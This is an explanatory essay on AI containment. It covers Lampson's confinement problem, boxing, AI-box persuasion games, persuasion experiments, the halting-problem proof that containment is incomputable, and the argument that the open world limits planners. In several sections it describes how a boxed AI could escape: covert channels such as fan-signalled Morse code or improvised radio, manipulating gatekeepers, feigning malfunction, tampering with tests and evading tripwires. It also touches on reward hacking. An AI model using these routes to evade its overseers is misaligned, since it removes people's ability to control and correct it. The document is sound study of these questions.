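# Whether capable AI systems can be contained: what closed games, hidden information and the open world tell us

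## What containment means and how a game differs from the open world

AI containment is the attempt to keep an AI system's effects on the world within set limits by restricting its surroundings, regardless of the system's goals. The restricted computing environment it runs in is called a box, or sandbox. An oracle is a contained system that may only answer questions. A gatekeeper is a person who can let a contained system out or who acts on its output. Programmers have long run untrusted software in sandboxes, but an AI system that plans better than the people guarding it is harder to contain. Writers have disagreed since at least the early 1990s about whether any box would hold such a system.

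Much of the intuition in that disagreement comes from chess. Computers beat the best human players, so people may reasonably expect a strong enough planner to beat them at everything else, including escaping containment. But chess is an odd basis for that expectation, because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can try out a line of play and take it back. Business, politics and war have none of these features, and people disagree about how much this difference protects them.

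### Containment and alignment

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, describe containment as a set of barriers to stop an unsafe AI from falsifying its own tests, manipulating the researchers, leaving dormant copies of itself in device firmware or breaking into computers on the internet. They use "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" interchangeably. They say that disconnecting the machine from the network is not enough, because it can still tamper with the tests, the monitoring and its own hardware. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) points out that a sandbox that allowed no interaction with the outside would be useless, except as an experiment to see whether the AI could break out. A useful box therefore needs a channel to people, who become part of its security.

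Alignment concerns the system's goals. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which divides the ways of controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. Capability control includes boxing, running the AI on inferior hardware or data, making it depend on rewards that humans hand out, and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically.

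Babcock and colleagues accept that a fully aligned system would not need containment. They regard containment as a tool for the testing period, while researchers work on value learning (programming an AI to learn what humans value and to further it) and corrigibility (programming it to help its makers correct it, or at least not resist). They want containment because they doubt that developers will get either right on the first try.

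Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give containment a larger role. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost, whatever went wrong. Safety training, monitoring of a model's reasoning and adversarial testing all act on the model, so the assurance they give depends on facts about learned behaviour that nobody can yet verify. A barrier in the software between the model and the world depends instead on an assumption they call effect exclusivity, which is that every outside effect of the contained system passes through the one checked interface. Their guarantee does not cover content, such as whether the system tells people the truth, so an oracle could talk its gatekeeper into something foolish without breaking the barrier.

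### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Some leaks are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read later. Less obviously, the program can encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It can hold a file open or leave it closed to signal a one or a zero to an accomplice program that tries to open the same file. It can also vary how heavily it computes, which the accomplice can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

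A program that keeps no memory between uses cannot leak anything if it is barred from calling any other program. Lampson thought such total isolation quite impractical. The alternative was to let the customer determine everything the program sends into its legitimate and covert channels, and to have the operating system enforce this, by slowing the program down if necessary. If enforcement is too burdensome, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate. This approach requires a complete list of channels, however, and Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to compile one for a system of even moderate complexity.

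Twenty years later, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported a proposal by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge, a science-fiction writer and mathematician, rejected the proposal, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed an experiment to test whether an AI that can only talk could persuade someone to release it. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" in response to the philosopher David Chalmers. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, explicitly traced the problem to Lampson. It also added another covert channel, noting that a system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code.

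Lampson's program leaked information for a human owner who was already outside, and the harm was a loss of secrecy. But an AI system with its own aims might first have to recruit an accomplice, and the harm would come from what the system did afterwards.

### Whether the box holds, and whether people could win if it did not

The glossary of *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system. It uses "containment" more broadly, to include measures in the rest of the world, such as enforcement. Both aim to keep the system from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Babcock and colleagues use different wording, but the glossary's terms help distinguish measures built into the system from measures outside it, which many arguments fail to do clearly.

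Whether a box holds depends on channels, software flaws and gatekeepers. Whether people could still win after an escape depends on what the system could then get hold of, how soon anyone noticed, and how well its plans worked among people and institutions it did not control. Even if a clever enough system will always get out, people may not lose, because operators may find it and shut it down the next day. Boxes may still be necessary if the world is too untidy for any planner to take over, since an escaped system could do a great deal of damage without taking over.

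Chess is the standard example of a machine outplanning people, so it is mostly relevant to what would happen after an AI system escaped. Comparing a chess position with a business negotiation helps show how far the example applies.

### Agents, states and plans

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. An observation, which they call a "percept", is what the sensors deliver at a given moment, and an action is what the agent does in response. The state of the environment is everything about it at that moment that affects what can happen next.

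In one chess ending, White has a king on f6 and a rook on a7, Black has only a king on h8, and it is White's turn. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, lists five things that make up the state: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. A photograph of the board would show only where the pieces stand, but a player who has followed the game knows all five. White has 21 legal actions. A plan is a course of action with an answer ready for every possible reply. White's plan here can be short: king to g6 leaves Black a single legal move, king to g8, and then rook to a8 is checkmate. The horizon of a plan is how far ahead it reaches, in this case three moves, counting both sides. Chess machines began with this kind of position. Shannon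 mentions a device that Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built in 1914, which played king and rook against king and forced mate however its human opponent replied.

Now suppose an AI agent is negotiating for a furniture maker that wants three years' supply of oak from a sawmill. The state includes the lowest price the mill would take, any offers it has from other buyers, what it owes the bank, and the condition of the forests it cuts. The agent's observations are a few emails, some remarks in meetings and the mill's published accounts. The agent's actions are whatever it can write, say or leave unsaid. It might plan to open with a low offer and then concede on the length of the contract in return for a better price. The horizon is a few weeks if the agent only has to get the contract signed, but three years or more if it has to make sure the furniture maker gets the oak.

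### What makes chess easy to plan in

In chess, both players see the whole board and know every previous move. Shannon, following the founders of game theory, calls this perfect information. In Russell and Norvig's terms, the environment is fully observable, because the agent has access to everything relevant to its choice. The sawmill negotiation is only partially observable, for two reasons. Nobody knows whether a storm will bring down half the forest next winter, and the mill knows its lowest price but the buyer doesn't. The second reason makes the negotiation a case of imperfect information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) lists negotiations, financial markets and military conflict as typical cases.

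They also explain why imperfect information makes it harder to choose a move. In chess, a player can in principle just pick the move that leads to the most valuable position. Under imperfect information, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done in other circumstances, because the opponent draws conclusions from the move. If only a desperate buyer would offer to pay in advance, the mill can infer from the offer that the buyer is desperate, but it learns little if comfortable buyers make the same offer.

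The rules of chess are also known, which is different from being able to see the whole state of the game. Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference with solitaire, where the player knows the rules but cannot see the face-down cards, and with a new video game, where the player may see the whole state on the screen but not know what the buttons do. The negotiating agent has incomplete knowledge of both the state and the rules, since no rulebook gives the probability that the mill's owner will walk out if given an ultimatum.

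The rules of chess also determine every legal move, about 30 in a typical position. Even so, Shannon calculated that a 40-move game allows some 10¹²⁰ variations, so a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. But because the list of moves is fixed, a program knows what it is searching through and can concentrate on the promising branches. Nobody could write out such a list for the sawmill. The agent could telephone a rival mill, propose a joint venture or say nothing for a week, and the sawmill could respond in a way the agent had never considered. The barrier that Moon and Varshney propose can be read as an attempt to give an AI system a list of legal moves, and effect exclusivity as the assumption that the system cannot act in any way that isn't on the list.

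Every chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and it can't go on forever because the rules declare a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Shannon chose chess partly because both the allowed moves and the goal are "sharply defined". Success is much less clearly defined for a signed contract, because the mill may still deliver late, ask to renegotiate or go bankrupt. An agent scored on price alone might sign with the mill most likely to fail. Russell and Norvig give another example of a bad score, in which a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot does best by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

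Perhaps the most useful property of chess is that a computer can play it against itself. A simulator is a program that plays out the results of actions quickly and accurately and can be restarted, and one is easy to write for a game with complete rules. A chess program can try the king move, compute exactly what follows, take the move back and try another. It can learn from millions of games before it plays a person. No simulator can show the agent exactly how the owner of the sawmill will respond, and the agent cannot take back an insulting first offer.

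Finally, a chess player has one opponent, whose gain is the player's loss, and the board stays the same while the player thinks. The negotiation involves the mill, its bank, rival buyers and two sets of lawyers. Their interests only partly conflict, since the buyer and the mill both want a deal. Prices also change while the parties deliberate.

Hidden information is only one of several properties that separate the open world from a closed game, though discussions of AI often focus on it alone, and AI has already coped with a great deal of it. In the board game Stratego, each player's pieces are hidden from the other, in more than 10³³ possible arrangements. The program that Sokota and colleagues built beat the most decorated human player by 15 games to 1, with 4 draws. But Stratego keeps the other features that make chess convenient for AI: known rules, listed moves, a definite winner, one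 opponent and a simulator. The researchers say their method holds practical promise only for problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

Russell and Norvig call chess "a tiny, well-behaved fragment of the real world", and Helmert (2025) says in *Environments and Problem Solving Methods*, a lecture at the University of Basel, that the real world combines all the properties that are unpleasant to handle. People have to handle these properties too, and the furniture maker's own staff, for example, cannot see the mill's lowest price either. We therefore cannot tell whom the difficulty favours just by listing the ways in which the world is harder than chess.

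That uncertainty has led to three views. One is that a sufficiently capable AI cannot be contained, another is that the open world limits any planner, however intelligent, and the third is that engineers can build containment that works. Their supporters disagree on five questions: whether hidden information weakens a superior planner, whether AI planning still works in environments without a simulator, how large an advantage a weaker side needs to win, what control theory (the mathematics of steering systems) requires to keep a system in check, and how well real containment of AI systems worked in 2026.

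## The view that a sufficiently capable AI cannot be contained

People who think containment must fail usually grant that a box can hold a weak system. Their claim is about what Bostrom calls superintelligence, a mind smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. They argue that people would build such a system only to use what it tells them, and that a mind so much smarter than its guards could use those conversations to escape. Some add an argument from chess, and others add a mathematical proof.

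### Why a box would leak

Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner would have about a year to think for every half-minute that passed outside. Vinge had little doubt that, over a period of years in the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. This example involves only what Vinge called a "weakly superhuman" mind, one that is merely faster than ours. He thought a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different, and illustrated the limits of speed with a dog's mind, which might not reach any human insight in a thousand years even if it ran extremely fast.

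In this story, the prisoner needs more than speed to escape. However long the prisoner thinks, he learns new facts only from the few messages the masters send in, and he gets out only if they act on his advice.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered a much tighter form of containment, in which developers would create the AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing inside act on anything outside, and watch it there until they knew whether it was benign. Chalmers called this ideal the leakproof singularity and judged it "impossible, or at least pointless". Watching the AI is the least that anyone could do with it, and even that lets some information out. The people watching could also release the AI, and it could try to persuade them by describing the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save if it had access to the outside world. Even if it couldn't talk to them,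 it could get them to let it out through its behavior, provided it knew enough about human psychology.

Chalmers therefore added a second condition, that information must not leak in. Developers should not talk to the system or give it information about people, and they should leave as few quirks as possible in the simulated world, because the system might infer from quirks that somebody had designed that world. Today's language models fail this condition because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers doubted that even strict isolation would hold a system far beyond human intelligence: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will." He still recommended simulated worlds for earlier and weaker systems. People could probably observe these systems for a while without giving them any control, and could slow the simulation down while deciding what to do.

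Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covers more practical boxes. The legal scholar John Danaher summarised the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Physical containment encloses the hardware, and informational containment restricts what goes in and out, in the extreme case to a text terminal that returns only "yes" or "no". Bostrom worries that physical containment may have holes nobody has noticed. For example, a computer with no network connection might still send radio signals by moving electrons in its own circuits. A metal enclosure would block those signals, but people would have to think of the problem before building it. Informational containment still leaves human gatekeepers, whom a clever system might trick. Bostrom also discusses tripwires, which would go off if the system tried to communicate by radio, gained abilities suddenly or changed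 internally in suspicious ways. An advanced system might evade them, and developers who kept setting them off might lose patience and weaken them.

In a talk the following year, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) put it more bluntly: "Sooner or later, it will out." He noted that human hackers find bugs all the time and get into disconnected networks by talking employees out of their account details. A superintelligence might pretend to malfunction to manipulate the programmers who came to inspect it, or hand over the blueprint of a useful technology with a hidden side effect. Bostrom concluded that the system must share our values so that it is still safe once it has escaped.

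Yampolskiy shared this distrust but drew a different practical conclusion. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, he advised never letting an AI out of its box and suggested limiting it to yes-or-no answers so that it would have less room to manipulate people.

*Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, quotes two writers who were not persuaded. The science writer Brian Clegg thought that Bostrom had given too little attention to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers simply to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Bostrom's talk answers both objections. He says that nobody knows where the off switch for the internet is, and that chimpanzees had reasons to switch off humanity but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them. This answer is strongest for a system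 that has already spread or that people have come to depend on. If the system still runs in one known building, cutting the power could well work, as long as somebody realises in time that it is necessary.

### Options that nobody has thought of

These writers each list ways out of a box, and suspect that their lists are incomplete. Yudkowsky (2015) turned that suspicion into a definition in *Cognitive uncontainability*. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The name is a little confusing here because it refers to what people can foresee, not what a box can hold.

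A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable for a novice if we consider only the board, because the novice cannot imagine everything it might play. In the wider world the same program is easy to contain in this sense, because the novice knows it will not reach out and upset the board. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player cannot surprise or beat a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky's strongest case is an agent that knows facts we do not. People in the 11th century would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics that explains why it works. An agent with that kind of advantage can win with a plan its opponents wouldn't understand even if they saw it in advance.

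This is more likely to happen in what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain, where the things that matter are entangled with many others. A real game of chess between two people is rich, though the rules of chess alone are not. A player can choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy or drug the opponent, swap two pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A computer in the same position might find a badly designed circuit that it could use as a radio. Yudkowsky thinks that almost every real-world problem is rich, or might be.

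Anyone building a box faces Lampson's difficulty with listing channels, made worse because the program may know more than the person making the list. This does not mean that a way out exists. A novice who cannot list a chess program's moves can still be sure that none of them leaves the board. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI can surprise us while being less competent than we are overall, because it searches where people find it hard to look. A surprising action is therefore weak evidence that a system would beat us in general. But a system may not need to be superhuman to find a hole that its guards have missed.

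### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that we can be confident a superintelligence would win even if we cannot foresee what it would do. Their example is Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They would have to play chess at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict what it will do and easier to predict that it will get whatever it is aiming for.

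Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the rules of chess determine every possible game, but nobody can work out all the consequences of those rules, and a stronger player knows more of them. When Stockfish makes a move that looks strange, the sensible conclusion is that the move is good for a reason we have not seen.

This reasoning is sound for chess, but it depends on three features of the game. First, skill can decide the result. It can't in a coin toss, and in tic-tac-toe it stops mattering once both players know the basics. Second, the two sides start roughly level. A large enough handicap can cancel any difference in skill, as chess games played at odds show. Third, both players see the whole board and know the rules, so a strange move by Stockfish can't be a mistake about something hidden. In the sawmill negotiation, by contrast, a strange offer from a very clever buyer might reflect deep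 insight or a wrong guess about the mill's debts.

Another reason we know Stockfish will win is that it has won so many games under the same rules. No AI system has a comparable record of steering the world.

The Stockfish argument therefore fits awkwardly with the idea of rich domains, because its support comes from a closed game and the idea of rich domains depends on the world being nothing like one. Supporters can reply that additional options favour whoever is best at finding them, which must be true in some contests. But that is a further claim about how well planning works in the open world, which evidence from chess cannot settle.

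The comparison is even less direct for a system that is still in its box. Its guards choose the hardware, the communication channel and the location of the off switch, which is like letting one player set up the board. To predict that the system will escape, we need a reason to think this setup leaves a way out. Vinge, Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all think the gatekeeper provides one.

### The AI-box games

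The usual reply is that a gatekeeper who has decided to refuse can keep refusing. In 2002, Yudkowsky began playing a game against people who made this reply. One player plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that would release the AI does not count, and the AI player may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, and can drop out of character, but has to stay in the conversation until the time is up.

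Some of the rules help the AI player. The gatekeeper has sole authority to release the AI, cannot consult anyone and cannot destroy the machine during the minimum time. The AI player also decides how any test of the AI turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that the AI has provided one, and both players must treat the cure as real.

Yudkowsky played the part of the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, promising to pay $10 if Russell held firm, and against David McFadzean that July for $20. Both let the AI out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games against people who offered stakes of up to thousands of dollars, such as $5,000 if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked "the person I turned into when I started to lose". Both losses came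 when the gatekeepers had serious money to lose, which may mean that having real money at stake makes people resist harder, but five games are far too few to tell.

Others have since tried the AI box experiment. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports two wins and proposes stricter rules, which forbid the gatekeeper from typing "k" after every message or browsing Facebook during the game. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes being certain of beating a housemate called Ra, then giving in after about four hours, with no money at stake. Afterwards Datawitch felt less able to resist manipulation than before and had no hope of holding out against a real superintelligence.

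These stories are hard to learn much from because the rules forbid either player to reveal what happened unless both agree. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent sceptics from reading a transcript and deciding that they would never have fallen for that. The secrecy also lets people speak more freely, and Datawitch said things to Ra that Datawitch would not want online. But outsiders cannot judge why a gatekeeper gave in. A commenter on Datawitch's account pointed out that some gatekeepers might have wanted to help spread concern about AI, or taken a private bribe. The commenter suggested that a trusted third party could read the logs to rule this out. Another commenter had won easily as gatekeeper and never reported it, and wondered how many others had done the same. A third offered to play gatekeeper for up to $100,000 against $10,000 and predicted that nobody would accept.

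The players are also volunteers who find the game interesting, and they all know that nothing happens if the AI gets out. Yudkowsky has called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair. They do count against the claim that no human could talk a forewarned person into opening the box, because a few people say it happened to them. But we can't infer from them how often it would happen, or how a team of guards would do if they could consult each other, walk away from the terminal and switch the machine off. Yudkowsky suggested trying versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left others to run them.

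### Controlled experiments on persuasion

Researchers have also measured how well AI systems persuade people who are not playing a game about AI. Until 2025, the results suggested that AI systems were about as persuasive as humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no overall difference, with a standardised effect of 0.02 in favour of the models, though results varied considerably between studies. One study that favoured the models, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with human persuaders who had a financial incentive, and measured how often people taking a quiz complied with each.

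Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Five of their 12 comparisons used models from the GPT-3 generation, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation. A gatekeeper would be talking at length with a much newer system.

The newest large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), is closer to that situation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

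To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policy issues, paid them to prepare and offered a top prize of £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

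| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among people who began by opposing the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In the last experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

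These results make it harder to believe that a gatekeeper could rely on out-arguing the system. But the people in the experiments had no particular reason to hold out, and their views on a policy could shift by a few points without consequence for them. A gatekeeper faces one decision, knows in advance what the system may want and can have a rule against deciding alone. Nobody has yet run an experiment of this size on people in that position.

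Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished when they held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the restrictions, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of under two points either way. Much of the advantage apparently came from the quantity of information. Lampson's suggestion to limit the rate of a leak that can't be closed may therefore work on persuasion too. Such a limit would not make the system harmless, since the slowed AI still persuaded people as well as some of the best debaters in the world. Vinge's prisoner could also use the wait to compose a better message.

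### A proof that no general test for harm can exist

Arguments about gatekeepers concern what people would probably do. Alfonseca and colleagues sought a stronger result, using the theory of what computers can calculate. They asked whether any procedure could reliably decide if letting an AI system act would harm people, even if we had a perfect box and could test the system inside it for as long as we liked.

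Their proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose there were such a program, called Halt. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if Halt's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". If we give Contrary its own text, Halt's answer is about Contrary itself, which then does the opposite. Halt is therefore wrong in this case, so a program that is always correct cannot exist.

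Alfonseca and colleagues then imagine a program called Harm. Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes and correctly answers whether running R on D would harm humans. A controller could use Harm to block the harmful programs and run all the others. To show that Harm is impossible, they construct a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and an input I and does two things in order:

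1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. It then runs a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

The first step harms nobody because T is isolated, and HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T stops on I. HaltHarm therefore harms humans exactly when T stops on I. If Harm could determine whether HaltHarm harms humans, it would also determine whether T stops. This works for any T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

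Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning that no single algorithm solves it in every case.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that an approximate solution may still be possible, with an error rate that is as small as we like but never zero. The version they circulated in 2016 did not include this concession. It is a bigger concession than it may appear, because they require a controller to stop a machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. The theorem rules out a controller that never lets harm through and never blocks a harmless program. A controller that blocked everything would never let harm through. Neither would a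 more useful one that ran only programs for which somebody had supplied a valid proof of safety. Both would sometimes block harmless programs, but they would make no other kind of mistake.

### Proving one program safe, and boxing a program without predicting it

The paper attracted a lot of press coverage, much of it suggesting that mathematicians had shown safe AI to be impossible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected the following month in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER accepted the theorem and traced it to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 result that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do. But engineers want to know about the particular program they are building, and they can often prove things about it. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though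 no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

Suppose a computer controls a floodgate on a dam, and a program does harm if it opens the gate. One program reads the water level every hour and prints it. Anyone who reads its few lines can see that it is safe, because it contains no command to open the gate. Another program searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and opens the gate if it finds one. To know whether this program is safe, we would have to settle the conjecture. A test that was right about every program would have to settle every conjecture of this kind, and no such test can exist. We can still tell that some programs are safe, including the one that prints the water level.

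An example from Alfonseca and colleagues has turned out to support CSER's point. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols before it stops as any program of its size can. They noted that about 40 candidates with five internal states remained that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People can go on settling particular cases, even though no method can do this for every size.

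Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that such proofs work only for very restricted programs and that a superintelligence useful enough to help with epidemics or climate change could not be one of them. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. Such a design looks less practical now than it did in 2021, since many AI agents are useful because they write and run new programs. CSER also acknowledged that a complex program's behaviour may be impossible to predict in practice, even if no theorem rules out predicting it, and called this a great potential source of risk.

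A box, however, can contain a program without predicting what it will do. Suppose that the dam's operators put a filter between the computer and the floodgate. The computer runs whatever program they give it, and the filter passes on anything the program prints but discards every command to open the gate. By examining only the filter and the wiring, we can prove that no program behind the filter will open the gate. The proof covers the program that hunts for a counterexample, even though we don't know whether that program will find one, and it would also cover a program written by a superintelligence. The halting problem doesn't arise, because we don't need to know what the program will do. Engineers who want machine-checked containers for AI systems rely on the same idea.

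The filter protects the dam only if effect exclusivity holds, and Bostrom's improvised radio would violate it. Like Moon and Varshney's barrier, the filter also doesn't block false content. If a program prints a false water level, the filter will pass it on, and the engineer on duty may open the gate by hand unless there is a second gauge to check it against.

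## The view that the open world limits any planner

Some writers accept that machines may come to reason far better than people. But they doubt that this would help an uncontained AI as much in business, politics or war as it does in chess, because so much in those fields depends on accidents and on what other people decide. If these writers are right, an escaped AI could still do great harm, as criminals and hostile states do, but people would have a reasonable chance of beating it.

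### Short-term and long-term AI

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, sort AI systems by the goals they pursue. A short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, software or a scientific paper. Winning a game of chess is also a short-term goal. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over the next decade, requires planning across years and large numbers of people. Nobody can be confident that a strategy for such a goal is good before carrying it out.

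Barak and Edelman think people could lose control to AI only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several important fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful. The second is necessary because a hostile AI would face people who had their own AI systems to write software, find security holes and design medicines. If systems without long-term goals were nearly as powerful at this work, the hostile AI would have no decisive advantage.

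Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can follow that reasoning and check later whether market share rose. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it chose strategies that nobody could explain so briefly. A chess engine may sacrifice its queen because it has calculated an answer to every reply through an enormous tree of variations. A board would have to follow a business plan of this kind blindly for years, and Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans would work anyway.

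Barak and Edelman doubt it mainly because forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look. A sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb does, but its lead shrinks as the horizon gets longer, until the rule of thumb does just as well. They expect the same of most complicated human affairs, so that beyond some horizon extra intelligence gives no advantage. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a simple rule can answer and questions that nobody can answer. AI should do best on the questions in between, so they think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive.

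People who hold this view also argue from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards it gets. Suppose the reward comes only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt. About 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000, so the system gets almost no rewards to learn from. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could still learn because it had few legal moves to choose from and could take them back.

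Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and saw no reason why long-term goals should reliably emerge from such training. Their example is GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word. If GPT-3 maximized the predictability of its whole output, it would write "blah" over and over, because after about ten repetitions the next one is almost certain. It doesn't, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text people had written.

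The argument also relies on people adding something to their AI tools, and chess suggests that this may not last. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would now be superfluous. Their case depends on leadership being different from chess, and for evidence they look at current leaders.

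### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman reproduce figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared how Swedish men in various occupations scored on the army's entrance tests. The average score is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so a man who scores 7 does better than about 84% of those tested.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
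|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

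The executives and politicians score lower than the other four groups but earn more than any of them. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. All of these groups have average scores less than one standard deviation above that average.

The figures show that people can get these jobs without exceptional scores, but not that a higher score wouldn't help them do the job. Boards and voters also want experience, charm and stamina. If a board looked for someone in the top tenth on each of three unrelated qualities, only one person in a thousand would qualify, so it would usually have to accept someone who fell short on at least one. The average leader would then score well below the top 0.1% even if every extra point made leaders better.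 Scores also rise with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.7, as we would expect if intelligence mattered more in harder jobs, though large companies may just have more candidates to choose from.

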